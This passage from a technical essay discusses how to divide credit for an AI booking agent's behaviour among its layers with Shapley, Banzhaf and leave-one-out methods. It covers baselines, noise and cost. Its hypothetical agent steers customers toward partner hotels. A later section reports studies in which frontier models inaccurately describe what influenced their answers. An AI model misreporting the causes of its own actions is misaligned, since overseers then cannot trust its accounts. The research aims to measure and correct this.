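That suggests choosing the question first and then a baseline that fits it. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that Shapley values explain a result in contrast to a set of background cases, so analysts should choose the set that matches the contrast they want to draw. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) starts from the people who ask for an explanation. They usually have in mind a different outcome from the one that occurred, and they may want to leave out factors that nobody can change.

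But the parties to a dispute can ask different questions. A developer can ask whether a rival's model would have behaved differently, and an operator can ask the same about a competitor's prompt. Both questions are reasonable, and each gives the asker the lowest share they get in the table of four divisions. Moving the disagreement to the choice of question is still useful, because people can argue about that without knowing any game theory.

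*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* helps people who want to reverse a decision by using a background of counterfactual cases, which have the opposite outcome. A rejected applicant can then see how the application differs from ones that would have succeeded. But an outcome can usually change in several ways. Changing either the prompt or the model could reduce the number of partner bookings an agent makes for a hotel customer, so the choice of counterfactual affects which layer looks responsible.

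### Normal and permitted baselines

Comparing a layer with normal practice is appealing because people often ask what was unusual about a case. In statistics, "normal" tends to mean the average. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates why an average can be a better baseline than all zeros, using a model that makes a prediction from a person's height, weight and gender. With a zero baseline, a man's gender gets no credit if the data code men as 0, but gets −10 if they code men as 1, even though the model and the man are the same. An average baseline gives the same credit under both codings.

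An average baseline may not describe any real case. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the average gender is half male and half female, which describes nobody in the data. An analyst also can't average two system prompts into a third. A typical prompt is real, but using one as the baseline hides the effect of common practices, and a firm could even make its own conduct more normal by persuading competitors to copy it.

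An analyst could instead use permitted conduct as the baseline, replacing each layer with something the rules allow. This suits an inquiry into a breach, when both the rule and the lawful alternative are clear. It works badly when no rule forbids the operator's line, because the line's nearest permitted replacement is then itself, and the operator's credit falls to zero. The total falls to 62 points, and training's share rises to 58.1 percent, even though the developer may not have broken a rule either. Where a rule does forbid the line, many different prompts would comply with the rule, and the operator has an incentive to propose the one that steers customers most as the replacement.

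### Averaging over a population

Instead of choosing one replacement, the analyst can draw many from a population. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show that the resulting Shapley values are simply the average of the values for each baseline:

φ* = (φ⁽¹⁾ + φ⁽²⁾ + … + φ⁽ⁿ⁾) / n

Suppose half of comparable operators write nothing about partner hotels and the other half use the usual prompt. The operator's line then gets (29 + 5.8)/2 = 17.4 points, training gets 25.8, the list order 15 and the user's clause 9.8. The total is 68 points, so the line's share is 25.6 percent. Averaging the line's percentage shares under the two baselines would give 24.7 percent instead, because that ignores the difference between the two totals.

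Averaging removes the need to choose one baseline, but someone must still choose the comparison group. The line's share would be 12.5 percent if 90 percent of that group used the usual prompt, and 37.5 percent if only 10 percent did. An operator could get the lower figure through the sensible-sounding restriction of comparing only services that earn commission.

Evidence from ordinary prediction models is more reassuring, as long as the candidate populations are similar. *RelShap* (2026) compares using a model's training data as the background with using the full dataset, and describes the difference as negligible when the two have the same distribution. It also cites research in which heavily skewed or deliberately manipulated background data substantially distorted the explanations. Collecting more prompts would therefore not help if they all came from the same kind of operator.

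An average can also describe a situation that never occurs. In the example, the line gets either 40.3 or 9.1 percent, depending on which kind of operator the analyst compares it with. The average, 25.6 percent, is a fair summary of the two comparisons, but a reader who sees only that figure can't tell how far apart the two results are.

### Searching for a neutral point

Several researchers have tried to calculate a neutral baseline. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) start from the decision a model's output is used to make. If a bank rejects every applicant whose predicted risk is above 50 percent, an output of exactly 50 percent gives the bank no reason to accept or reject the applicant. They call this output the neutrality value and look for inputs that produce it.

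Many combinations of inputs could produce the neutrality value. For a network with a single layer, Izzo and colleagues narrow them down by moving every input the same fraction of the way across its own range. Inputs that raise the output start at their lowest values, inputs that reduce it start at their highest, and the search stops when the output reaches the neutrality value. Larger networks need a search through every layer, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

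They compared this neutral baseline with four others, which used zeros, averages, draws from the data and the most distant case. They tested them on 100 synthetic datasets with five independent features each, and on records of credit-card clients with 23 features. As they removed features in order of importance, the model's confidence fell steadily to zero only with the neutral baseline. That result is close to guaranteed, because the neutral baseline is the point where the model favours neither answer. In a separate test, they replaced the top-ranked features with averages, retrained the model and measured how much worse it became. Draws from the data did best on the synthetic datasets, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit-card records.

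This works when a decision has a real threshold, but a hotel booking has no obvious one. Treating an even chance of a partner booking as neutral leaves only 32 points to divide, while treating the chain's natural 10 percent as neutral leaves 72, so whoever sets the threshold has considerable power over the result. System prompts also have no lowest and highest values to search between.

Ren and colleagues use simplicity as their criterion: the best baseline leaves the fewest interaction terms. They illustrate it with this function:

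f = w · (p − 2) · (q − 3)

When p is 3 and q is 4, the output is w. With baselines of 2 for p and 3 for q, removing either input takes the output to zero, so the function has only a joint term and each input gets w/2. With a baseline of 1 for both, the output starts at 2w, the separate terms are −4w for p and −3w for q, and the joint term is 6w. The Shapley values are then −w for p and 0 for q, so one of two equally important inputs appears harmful and the other appears irrelevant.

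One method learns the simplest baseline from data. On 100 generated functions with known answers, it found the right baseline values about 98 percent of the time. On another set of functions, the learned baseline gave correct Shapley values for every input, compared with 82.88 percent for a zero baseline and 72.63 percent for an average one. But the correct answers in that comparison came from the same simplicity principle, so the perfect score shows that the method finds the simplest baseline but is weaker evidence that the simplest baseline is the right one. The gap was smaller on a decision tree for handwritten digits, where the structure of the tree supplied the answers. There the learned baseline scored 96.84 percent, against about 93 percent for the alternatives.

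Choosing the baselines that leave the fewest interaction terms doesn't settle the hotel dispute. The original baselines leave five terms, and so does using no model as the baseline for training, yet training gets 26.4 percent of the credit in one case and 51.6 percent in the other. Using the deployed model as its own baseline would leave only four terms, but training would get no credit. Learning one baseline from many different inputs prevents this kind of degenerate answer, but a dispute about one agent provides only one case to learn from.

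The test Lu proposed for neutral words fails here too, because both the pretrained model and the rival's model pass it. Each books a partner hotel in 10 percent of runs when no other layer is present. They differ only in how they respond to the operator's line, and that difference reduces training's share from 26.4 percent to 2.6 percent.

### What comparisons of baselines have found

The largest comparison with human readers is by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They tested eight ways of representing a missing feature on five datasets, including real card payments, with two kinds of prediction model. Then 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews, deciding in each whether the case was a risk. They saw either no explanation or an explanation based on one of the eight methods, always in the same layout.

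No version reliably improved the accuracy of people's decisions, but the version affected how they felt about the explanations. Drawing each missing feature independently from the data raised the odds that a reader would call the explanation clear by 52 percent relative to the average, while an all-zeros baseline lowered those odds by 43 percent. Conditional baselines raised the odds of greater confidence by 58 percent compared with showing no explanation. No version did best on every statistical measure. The one that used only background cases with a particular range of model outputs gave the most concentrated explanations, but also the ones most sensitive to small changes in the input.

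Readers in this study became more confident without making better decisions, so an arbitrator should be cautious when one division of credit seems clearer or more convincing than another. The study covers financial and medical risk scores, so it doesn't show how people would react to shares of credit for an agent's booking.

The baseline can also change less visibly, because SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley explanations, often replaces a large background dataset with a smaller summary. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations from such a summary, made up of cluster centres, with explanations from the full background. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, 78 to 90 percent of the comparisons, depending on the type of model, crossed the paper's threshold for disagreement about the three most important features. For a decision tree,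 the figure was 89 percent with the summary and 6 percent with 100 randomly drawn borrowers in place of the summary.

The summary also gave very similar results from run to run, so repeating the calculation would not have revealed the problem. Hwang and colleagues point out that compressing the background changes the quantity the software estimates. They don't call the difference an error, since neither background is the only correct one.

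The earlier *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) explained a model of Californian house prices with four backgrounds and found that random cases, cluster centres and the full training data gave very similar results. Only a background built around the lowest price in the data gave different results, because every explanation then described what made a house worth more than the minimum. These findings are compatible with those of Hwang and colleagues, who also measured differences that were small in absolute terms. Small differences are enough to reorder features with similar values, so a division of credit can look stable on a chart even when the order of the shares changes.

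Scoring the quality of explanations doesn't necessarily help in choosing a baseline. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) applies Shapley values to neural operators, networks that learn to solve physical equations. Switching between a zero and an average baseline hardly changed the score for faithfulness to the model. But in one example, which simulated flow through porous material, the paper reports "grave differences" between the two baselines in the credit given to each region. Both explanations could pass the test because each was compared with a reference calculated from its own baseline. All four hotel divisions would pass too, because each is calculated exactly from its own table. The paper recommends choosing the baseline case by case.

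None of these studies concerns the layers of an AI agent, and most involve more than four players, so an analyst can infer little about a real agent from the sizes of their effects. The studies do show that baseline effects can persist even when the calculation is careful, and that analysts cannot rely on readers' confidence or standard quality scores to detect them.

### When the parties choose their own baselines

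*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) examines explanations from companies with an interest in the result. According to the paper, such a company can influence the explanation method, the method's settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary and the reference data. To illustrate the effect of the method, the paper applies four methods to a model's prediction for one person in an income dataset. Although the model and data stay the same, one method gives a large role to the first feature and another ranks the ninth highest.

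The paper argues that this freedom is enough to produce explanations that nobody can successfully contest, even if the company never designs its model to fool a particular method. It adds that a company has less reason to be candid in a single exchange than in a long relationship where its reputation is at stake. A party can choose a flattering baseline without lying. In the hotel comparison, for example, every figure is correct for its baseline.

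Suppose a mediator tries to be fair by letting each company choose the baseline for its own layer. The developer picks the rival's model and the operator picks the usual prompt. Together, these stand-ins already produce partner bookings in 39.6 percent of runs, which leaves 42.4 points to divide:

| | Training | List order | Operator's line | User's clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original baselines | 19 (26.4%) | 15 (20.8%) | 29 (40.3%) | 9 (12.5%) |
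| Each company's choice | 3.3 (7.7%) | 15 (35.4%) | 8.9 (20.9%) | 15.3 (36.0%) |

The user's clause now gets more credit than any other layer, although the user proposed nothing and the agent hasn't changed. Twelve points used to depend on the developer's training, the operator's line and the user's clause together. Most of those points no longer depend on this developer's training or this operator's line. They still depend on the clause, whose baseline is deletion, so the user gets most of that credit. A layer with a bare baseline gains credit whenever the layers it works with get baselines closer to what was actually used. Users are the least likely to be involved when companies agree on baselines, so somebody should check the user's share in particular.

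### Reporting a range

Reporting the division of credit under several baselines avoids having to defend one baseline as the only correct choice. Hwang and colleagues similarly recommend publishing the spread of explanations from repeated runs of SHAP instead of a single explanation. For baselines, a range is better than a probability distribution, which would require someone to decide how likely or important each baseline is.

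A range of shares can be too wide to settle anything, and a party that expects to lose can deliberately widen it by proposing an absurd baseline. A baseline with no model is a good candidate for exclusion, since no operator could have sold a booking agent without one. The question being asked should determine which baselines are included, and the range then shows how much the shares depend on the choice among them.

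For the hotel agent, a workable procedure has five steps.

1. **Name every baseline before running the agent.** The analyst should record the exact replacement text, the model version, the list order and the question that each baseline serves. Each party can propose baselines for every layer, including those of its opponents, and should explain why each one was a realistic alternative.

2. **Combine the baselines.** Changing one at a time would have missed the case in which the user's clause came first. Three stand-ins for training and two for the line give six divisions. These need 48 cells instead of 16, although 12 of them are zero by definition because they have no model.

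3. **Publish the full table of values.** It should come with the starting value, the total to be divided, each layer's points and percentages, and the leave-one-out effects.

4. **Give the range for each layer.** Random error is a separate source of uncertainty and needs its own figures.

5. **List the rankings that survive.** A ranking survives if it holds under every combination in the range.

The six divisions for the hotel agent are:

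| Stand-in for training | Stand-in for the line | Points | Training | List order | Operator's line | User's clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Deleted | 72 | 26.4% | 20.8% | 40.3% | 12.5% |
| Pretrained model | Usual prompt | 64 | 50.9% | 23.4% | 9.1% | 16.6% |
| Rival's model | Deleted | 72 | 2.6% | 20.8% | 61.5% | 15.0% |
| Rival's model | Usual prompt | 42.4 | 7.7% | 35.4% | 20.9% | 36.0% |
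| No model | Deleted | 82 | 51.6% | 10.2% | 29.3% | 8.9% |
| No model | Usual prompt | 82 | 73.1% | 10.2% | 5.9% | 10.9% |

Training's share now ranges from 2.6 to 73.1 percent, and the line's from 5.9 to 61.5 percent. In the four divisions at the start, the list order always ranked above the user's clause. Even that ranking fails here, so no ranking of any two layers holds in all six combinations.

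Agreeing on a single baseline changes this considerably. If the parties treat an absent line as a deleted one, the line ranks above the list order, which ranks above the user's clause, whichever stand-in they use for training. If they use the usual prompt instead, the line ranks below both the list order and the clause in every case. The operator's place among those three layers therefore depends on whether the parties compare it with a business that gave no instruction about partner hotels or with one that did what its competitors usually do, which they can debate in plain language.

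## Running the comparison: runs, noise and cost

Once the parties have agreed on an outcome and a set of baselines, someone has to run the agent to fill in the table. The percentages in the hotel table are invented, so they are exact. In a real table, every cell would be an estimate from a limited number of runs, and its error would carry over into the shares of credit.

### Filling in the 16 cells

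For the hotel agent, the analyst could proceed as follows.

1. Build a sandbox: a closed copy of the booking site with fixed hotels, prices and free rooms, and a payment tool that charges nobody. Reset it after every run, or an earlier booking may use up the last room.

2. Keep everything except the four layers the same. This includes the request for a hotel in Lyon, the tools, the time limit, the scripted reply to any question from the agent, and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is.

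3. Assemble the 16 configurations and read the complete text that the model receives in each.

4. Try every configuration a few times and look for any that can't finish a booking.

5. Choose the number of runs, then shuffle all the runs together. If the analyst finished one configuration before starting the next, a change on the provider's servers could look like the effect of a layer.

6. Keep every run, including the ones that crashed, and store the full logs.

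The trial runs are meant to catch configurations broken by replacing a layer. A simple check is to ask each configuration to book a named hotel outside the chain. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn about the same problem in *SkillShapley*, which divides credit among the steps of an agent's written instructions. Removing one intermediate step can make a whole procedure fail, so a large Shapley value may show only that later steps depended on that step.

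At 100 runs per configuration, the table's 16 configurations take 1,600 runs. The six combinations of baselines compared earlier require 36 configurations, or 3,600 runs. At an assumed €0.50 per run, these would cost €800 and €1,800. Retraining a model to provide the baseline for training could cost far more than either.

### How precise 100 runs are

If an action has probability p, the proportion of r independent runs in which it happens has a standard error of:

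√( p(1 − p) / r )

With p at one half and r at 100, the standard error is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. About 95 percent of the time, the measured figure will be within two standard errors of the true one. The standard error is largest when p is one half and falls to 3 points when p is 10 or 90 percent, so 5 points is a cautious estimate for every cell of the hotel table.

Each rule multiplies the cells by fixed weights and adds them up. When the cells' errors are independent, the variance of the result is the variance of one cell times the sum of the squared weights.

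| Rule | Cells used for one layer, with the size of their weights | Sum of squared weights | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2 cells at 1 | 2 | 5 × √2 = 7.1 points |
| Shapley | 4 cells at 1/4, 12 cells at 1/12 | 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 | 5 × √(1/3) = 2.9 points |
| Banzhaf | 16 cells at 1/8 | 1/4 | 5 × √(1/4) = 2.5 points |

A layer's Banzhaf value is the average of the eight cells with that layer minus the average of the eight without it, so it compares 800 runs with another 800. The leave-one-out effect compares 100 runs with another 100.

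Leave-one-out's disadvantage shrinks if the analyst allocates the runs differently. Leave-one-out needs only five cells, and dividing 1,600 runs equally among them reduces its error to 4.0 points. An operator who only wants to know what deleting its line would do can put 800 runs into each of two cells and get an error of 2.5 points.

Comparing two layers is harder than measuring one. The Shapley values of training and the list order are 19 and 15 points, but with 100 runs per cell the difference has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be chance. To make the gap twice its standard error, the analyst would need about 350 runs per cell, or 5,600 in total. The operator's line leads training by 10 points, and 100 runs per cell are enough to establish that lead.

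Rare actions need many more runs. If an agent does something harmful in 1 percent of runs, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 runs will include no case of it. If adding a layer raises that rate to 2 percent, it takes about 1,200 runs with the layer and another 1,200 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error.

All these figures are for repeated runs of one request. If the dispute is about customers in general, the analyst should use many different requests and give the same ones to every configuration. Precision then depends on the number of requests as well as the number of runs, since running one request a thousand times reveals little about others.

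### Random errors and consistent errors

Lin and colleagues prove general limits on how much errors in a table can affect the credit. They measure the table's error as the square root of the sum of its cells' squared errors, and the credit's error in the same way across layers. For four layers, the credit's error can be up to 2.24 times the table's error under leave-one-out, 0.71 times under Shapley and 0.5 times under Banzhaf.

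They also show that these rules are extremes in robustness among rules that keep a layer's credit between its smallest and largest marginal contributions. If a rule must also treat identical layers equally, Banzhaf is the most robust and leave-one-out the least. If the credit must instead sum to the total, Shapley is the most robust. Adding the layers in one fixed order is among the least robust rules of that kind and can almost double the error in the table. The time-order figures for the hotel agent would therefore be much noisier than its Shapley values.

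If each cell can be off by 5 points, a layer's credit can be off by 10 in the worst case under any of the three rules. In practice, errors like this come from biased measurement. If a faulty scoring program adds 5 points to every cell that contains the operator's line, the line's credit rises by 5 points under all three rules. Extra runs won't correct this, and neither will averaging over many cells, which only cancels random errors.

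Wang and Jia ask how much noise it takes to put two players in the wrong order. Their "safety margin" is the smallest error in the table that could reverse the ranking of a pair that the true values clearly separate. Banzhaf has the largest margin of all the semivalues, the rules that need not satisfy efficiency. Their formulas give these margins, with leave-one-out's set to 1:

| Number of players | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
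|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 512 |

When there are many players, Banzhaf rankings can be much more consistent between runs than Shapley or leave-one-out rankings. In one of Wang and Jia's tests, the players were training images and only the randomness of training varied between runs. For 20 of the images, the rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.86 under Banzhaf, 0.04 under Shapley and 0.001 under leave-one-out. But a stable ranking isn't always the most useful one. When Wang and Jia used the values to find mislabelled examples, Banzhaf did best on only six of 13 datasets.

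With four layers, Banzhaf values have little advantage in precision over Shapley values. An analyst who wants credit that sums to the total can use Shapley values and match Banzhaf's precision by running each configuration 133 times instead of 100.

### Which axioms survive random outputs

The Shapley axioms assume that each coalition has one fixed value, but an agent can act differently each time it runs. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine three of the axioms in *llmSHAP* and find that which ones still hold depends on whether the analyst measures each coalition once and reuses the result, or runs it again for every comparison.

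| Axiom | New runs for every comparison | One stored value per coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: the credit sums to the total | Not guaranteed | Holds |
| Symmetry: equal measured contributions get equal credit | Holds | Holds |
| Null player: no measured contribution gets no credit | Holds | Holds |

Efficiency requires the credits to sum to the total, which happens only if the values of the intermediate coalitions cancel out. For example, the hotel agent's 50 percent with training and the line raises the credit of those two layers and lowers the credit of whichever layer comes next. If this value is measured separately for each credit, and one measurement gives 53 percent and another 48, the difference stays in the sum. Averaging several runs for each measurement reduces the discrepancy, but only using the same average for every credit removes it.

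Symmetry and the null player axiom hold only for measured contributions. A layer with no real effect will almost never show a difference of exactly zero in all eight comparisons, so its measured credit will usually be slightly above or below zero.

Storing the values also cuts the number of measurements for four layers from 64 to 16, and the extra 48 wouldn't make any single layer's Shapley value more precise. An analyst who can run 64 batches would do better to put four in each of the 16 cells, which halves every error.

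Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-4.1 mini by asking it to name a likely disease from a list of symptoms. The version that reused stored values stayed closer to the version with new runs than leave-one-out did. The test was limited because they used only one model and the version they treated as correct was itself random. They caution that stored values can make an agent look more predictable than it is. Publishing the number of runs and the standard error for each cell would reduce that risk.

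### A complete table for five components

*More Is Not Always Better* has the fullest published example of such a table for an agent, covering five components. All five are blocks of text in the system prompt. Three of them instruct the model to plan before acting (planning), keep track of facts (memory) and assess each step (reflection). The other two describe commands for searching and submitting an answer (tools) and set a format for the model's reasoning (reasoning).

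The main experiment ran Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, HotpotQA and GSM8K, in all 32 configurations. HotpotQA answers receive an F1 score from 0 to 1, which measures how much their words overlap with the correct answer. GSM8K answers are scored as right or wrong.

| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
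| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

The paper attributes 70 percent of the value on HotpotQA to tools, but that percentage is based on absolute values. With their signs included, the five values sum to 0.164, and tools account for about 108 percent of the net change.

The tools block has a large Shapley value partly because it contains the command for submitting an answer, so agents without the block had no proper way to finish. They averaged 0.043 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.204 for agents with it. The paper acknowledges that the Shapley value combines the usefulness of tools with access to this command. Keeping the command in all 32 configurations would have separated the two.

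A control that uses meaningless text as padding has a similar weakness. Agents with two or four real components scored 0.198 and 0.177, while agents with the same amount of padding scored 0.031 and 0.024. The padded agents did about as badly as agents without the tools block, so they may have been unable to submit their answers.

For HotpotQA, the study repeated 16 of the 32 configurations with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. The agent with only tools averaged 0.233 and the complete agent 0.177. (The latter figure matches the Shapley value of tools by coincidence.) The simpler agent won with eight of the ten seeds, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. All the other comparisons rest on one seed:

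| Model and benchmark | Seeds | Smaller agent | Its score | Complete agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 10 | Tools only | 0.233 | 0.177 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1 | Tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.430 | 0.240 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, HotpotQA | 1 | Tools, reflection | 0.441 | 0.372 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 1 | Tools only | 0.226 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 1 | Tools only | 0.233 | 0.218 |
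| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 1 | Tools only | 0.396 | 0.398 |

The Shapley values also come from one seed, because only that seed was run on all 32 configurations. Single-seed scores can be misleading. With the original seed, the agent with everything except memory scored 0.254, the third-best result of all. Over ten seeds it averaged 0.170, the lowest of the 11 configuration averages the paper lists.

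Planning's negative value looks more reliable. The paper's 95 percent interval for it, from −0.055 to −0.003, doesn't account for differences between seeds, but adding planning also lowered the average score over ten seeds. The average fell from 0.233 to 0.222 for the agent with only tools, from 0.215 to 0.181 for the agent with tools and reasoning, and from 0.220 to 0.170 for the agent with tools, reasoning and reflection.

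The largest interaction is less certain. With the original seed, reasoning and reflection each made the tools-only agent worse, but the effect of adding both was 0.126 better than the sum of their separate effects. Averaged over ten seeds, this difference falls to 0.045. The paper calls the interaction exploratory, which seems right.

The study also finds that a formula with one fixed effect per component explains 91.6 percent of the variance among the 32 HotpotQA scores, and concludes that the components' effects are mostly additive. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the presence or absence of tools alone accounts for about 86 percent of the variance in the published table. The fixed effects of the other four components explain only about two-fifths of the remaining variance, and the rest could reflect interactions among them as well as noise.

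### When there are too many layers to run every combination

Ten layers need 1,024 configurations, and 20 need more than a million. An analyst who splits a long system prompt into separate instructions can quickly reach this many layers and will have to estimate the credit from a sample of the configurations.

The most direct method estimates the Shapley values from a random sample of orders instead of all of them. With ten layers, each order requires running 11 configurations and gives one marginal contribution for every layer. The error halves each time the number of orders quadruples.

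The analyst can also run a sample of coalitions and fit a regression that gives each layer one fixed effect. If the regression includes every coalition and weights them equally, those effects are the Banzhaf values. Lin and colleagues note that LIME, a widely used explanation method based on weighted regression, includes leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values as special cases. The weights given to the coalitions determine which rule the regression estimates.

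Banzhaf values take especially few runs to estimate. Wang and Jia's method draws coalitions at random and, for each player, subtracts the average outcome without that player from the average outcome with it, so every run helps to estimate every player's value. Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue can be estimated by such a simple comparison of averages. For a yes-or-no outcome, 1,600 runs in randomly chosen coalitions give a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points or less for each layer, whether there are four layers or 20.

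*SkillShapley* uses a more selective method. It covers agent "skills", which are files of written instructions for tasks such as filling in an offer letter, and treats each block of instructions as a player. The method first runs the agent with no blocks, with all of them, with each block alone and with each block left out in turn. It then uses configurations that differ by one block from several already run, so each new result gives several marginal contributions. Later runs focus on the blocks and coalition sizes where contributions vary most or observations are few.

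| Skill | Blocks | Configurations for exact values | Largest budget for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer letters | 10 | 1,024 | 300 |
| Factory scheduling | 9 | 512 | 243 |
| Dialogue parsing | 11 | 2,048 | 363 |

In Liu and colleagues' plotted comparison, this method came closer to the exact values at small budgets than four simpler estimators did. They call it a biased approximation because it deliberately samples some regions more than others. They scored each configuration on only three test cases, so its score could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The "exact" values are therefore exact only for those three cases, and different cases could change them considerably.

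That may be acceptable for someone deciding which instructions to trim, but a developer and an operator in a dispute would do better to agree on a few layers of instructions and measure every combination of those layers.

### Asking the agent what influenced it

Asking the agent why it chose the partner hotel is much cheaper. If it could reliably report that the operator's line was the reason, one question might replace hundreds of runs.

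Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested such reports by removing the information in question. They gave models questions along with a user's suggested answer and told them to finish by naming any information they had relied on. Then they removed the suggestion and asked each question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had first given the suggested answer and repeated it in at most one of the four reruns. They counted it as non-influential if the model had first given a different answer, or had given the suggested one and repeated it in at least three reruns.

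The models' reports were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50, the score for guessing, and 0.66. Nine of them acknowledged only 1 to 31 percent of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55 percent, but it also wrongly acknowledged 23 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference.

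Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller models on their own answers, after correcting the final statement of influence to match what the removals had shown. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy improved in all four:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 |

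The training helped much less when the suggested answer was in the system prompt, which is where the hotel operator's line would be. Accuracy there went from 0.62 to 0.63 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.72 to 0.68 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.52 to 0.58 for the smaller DeepSeek model. The training examples hadn't included notes in the system prompt, so adding some might help, but the study didn't test this. Training on user suggestions alone lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy at reporting the influence of tool results from 0.72 to 0.53.

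Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, ask models a wider range of questions about their own behaviour, including which part of a prompt would matter most if removed. In one example, they added a misleading statement to a simple mathematics problem. This changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, though both models had predicted that their answers wouldn't change. Reinforcement learning improved the overall scores of three open models. But models weren't consistently better at predicting themselves than at predicting one another, and Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Zeng and colleagues therefore don't treat the improvement as evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its answers.

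Even a perfectly accurate self-report of this kind would show only whether removing each layer on its own would change the action, so an agent with redundant layers could truthfully deny relying on any of them. Self-reports may still help an analyst with 50 instructions decide which to test first. For high-stakes uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend checking self-reports by rerunning the model without each piece of information.

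## What a share shows about influence and responsibility

In the invented hotel table, the operator's line has a Shapley value of 29 points, or 40.3 percent of the change in partner bookings. A customer who felt cheated might quote that figure to argue that the line made a difference, that the operator had power over the outcome, that the operator is to blame, or that the operator should pay 40.3 percent of the compensation. Running the agent can show that the line made a difference, but the other three claims need further facts.

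| Claim | What an analyst can measure | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The line made a difference | Bookings with and without the line | An agreed outcome and baseline |
| The operator had power over the outcome | Bookings under each setting the operator could have chosen | What the operator was free to change |
| The operator is to blame | How far the operator's choice raised the chance of harm | What the operator knew, intended and owed its customers |
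| The operator should pay | The money that customers lost | A legal rule or a contract |

An operator's share of the credit depends on the instruction it wrote, but its power also depends on what else it could have written. Suppose an instruction to avoid partner hotels would have cut partner bookings to 4 percent. The operator could then have chosen a rate as low as 4 percent or as high as 82, a range of 78 points. An operator who wrote nothing would have had the same range but no share of the credit. If a contract with the hotel chain required the wording, both the share and the range overstate the operator's power.

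### Influence and shares of a prize

Voting theorists have had to separate two meanings of power, which Felsenthal and Machover (2004) call I-power and P-power in *A Priori Voting Power*. I-power is a voter's potential influence over a committee's decisions. P-power is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that goes to the winning side.

In an invented committee, the chair has two votes, two other members have one each, and a proposal needs three to pass. The chair's vote is decisive in three of the four ways the others can vote, and each of the other members' votes is decisive in one of four, so their Banzhaf values are 75, 25 and 25 percent. These sum to 125 percent because several voters can be decisive in the same ballot. But if the winners had €6 million to divide, the payments would have to sum to €6 million. The Shapley value gives the chair €4 million and each of the other members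 €1 million.

In *Voting power measurement* (2005), Felsenthal and Machover trace how researchers confused the two ideas. They object that people treated influence like money, which players can add up and hand to one another.

An agent's layers gain nothing from a booking, so their role is better described as influence than as a share of a prize. The Banzhaf value of the operator's line can be read directly as influence. If each other layer were equally likely to be present or absent, adding the line would raise partner bookings by 28 points on average. For this reading, it doesn't matter that the four Banzhaf values sum to 69 instead of 72. However, the assumption of equal chances suits a committee whose members' views are unknown better than a product whose settings are known. For the agent as sold, the line's influence is its leave-one-out effect of 52 points.

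The Shapley value fits when a fixed sum has to be divided, such as compensation or a commission. For the hotel agent, it differs from the Banzhaf value by only one percentage point, so the choice between them affects what the number means more than its size. Calling 40.3 percent "the operator's share of the influence" would repeat the confusion that Felsenthal and Machover describe.

### Responsibility without a fixed total

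A measure of responsibility doesn't have to divide anything. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the intuition that each supporter of a candidate who wins 11–0 is less responsible for the victory than each supporter of one who wins 6–5. Their degree of responsibility is:

1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make this voter's vote decisive. In an 11–0 win, five others would have to switch, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every supporter is already decisive, so the degree is 1.

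The other rules can be applied to the same elections by treating each of the winner's supporters as a player and a vote for the loser as the baseline:

| Each supporter's score | 11–0 win | 6–5 win |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.17 | 1 |
| Shapley | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Banzhaf | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The Banzhaf value changes in the wrong direction for this purpose. It is lower with five other supporters than with ten, because it averages over everything they might have done, and five out of five supporting the candidate is a rarer combination than five out of ten.

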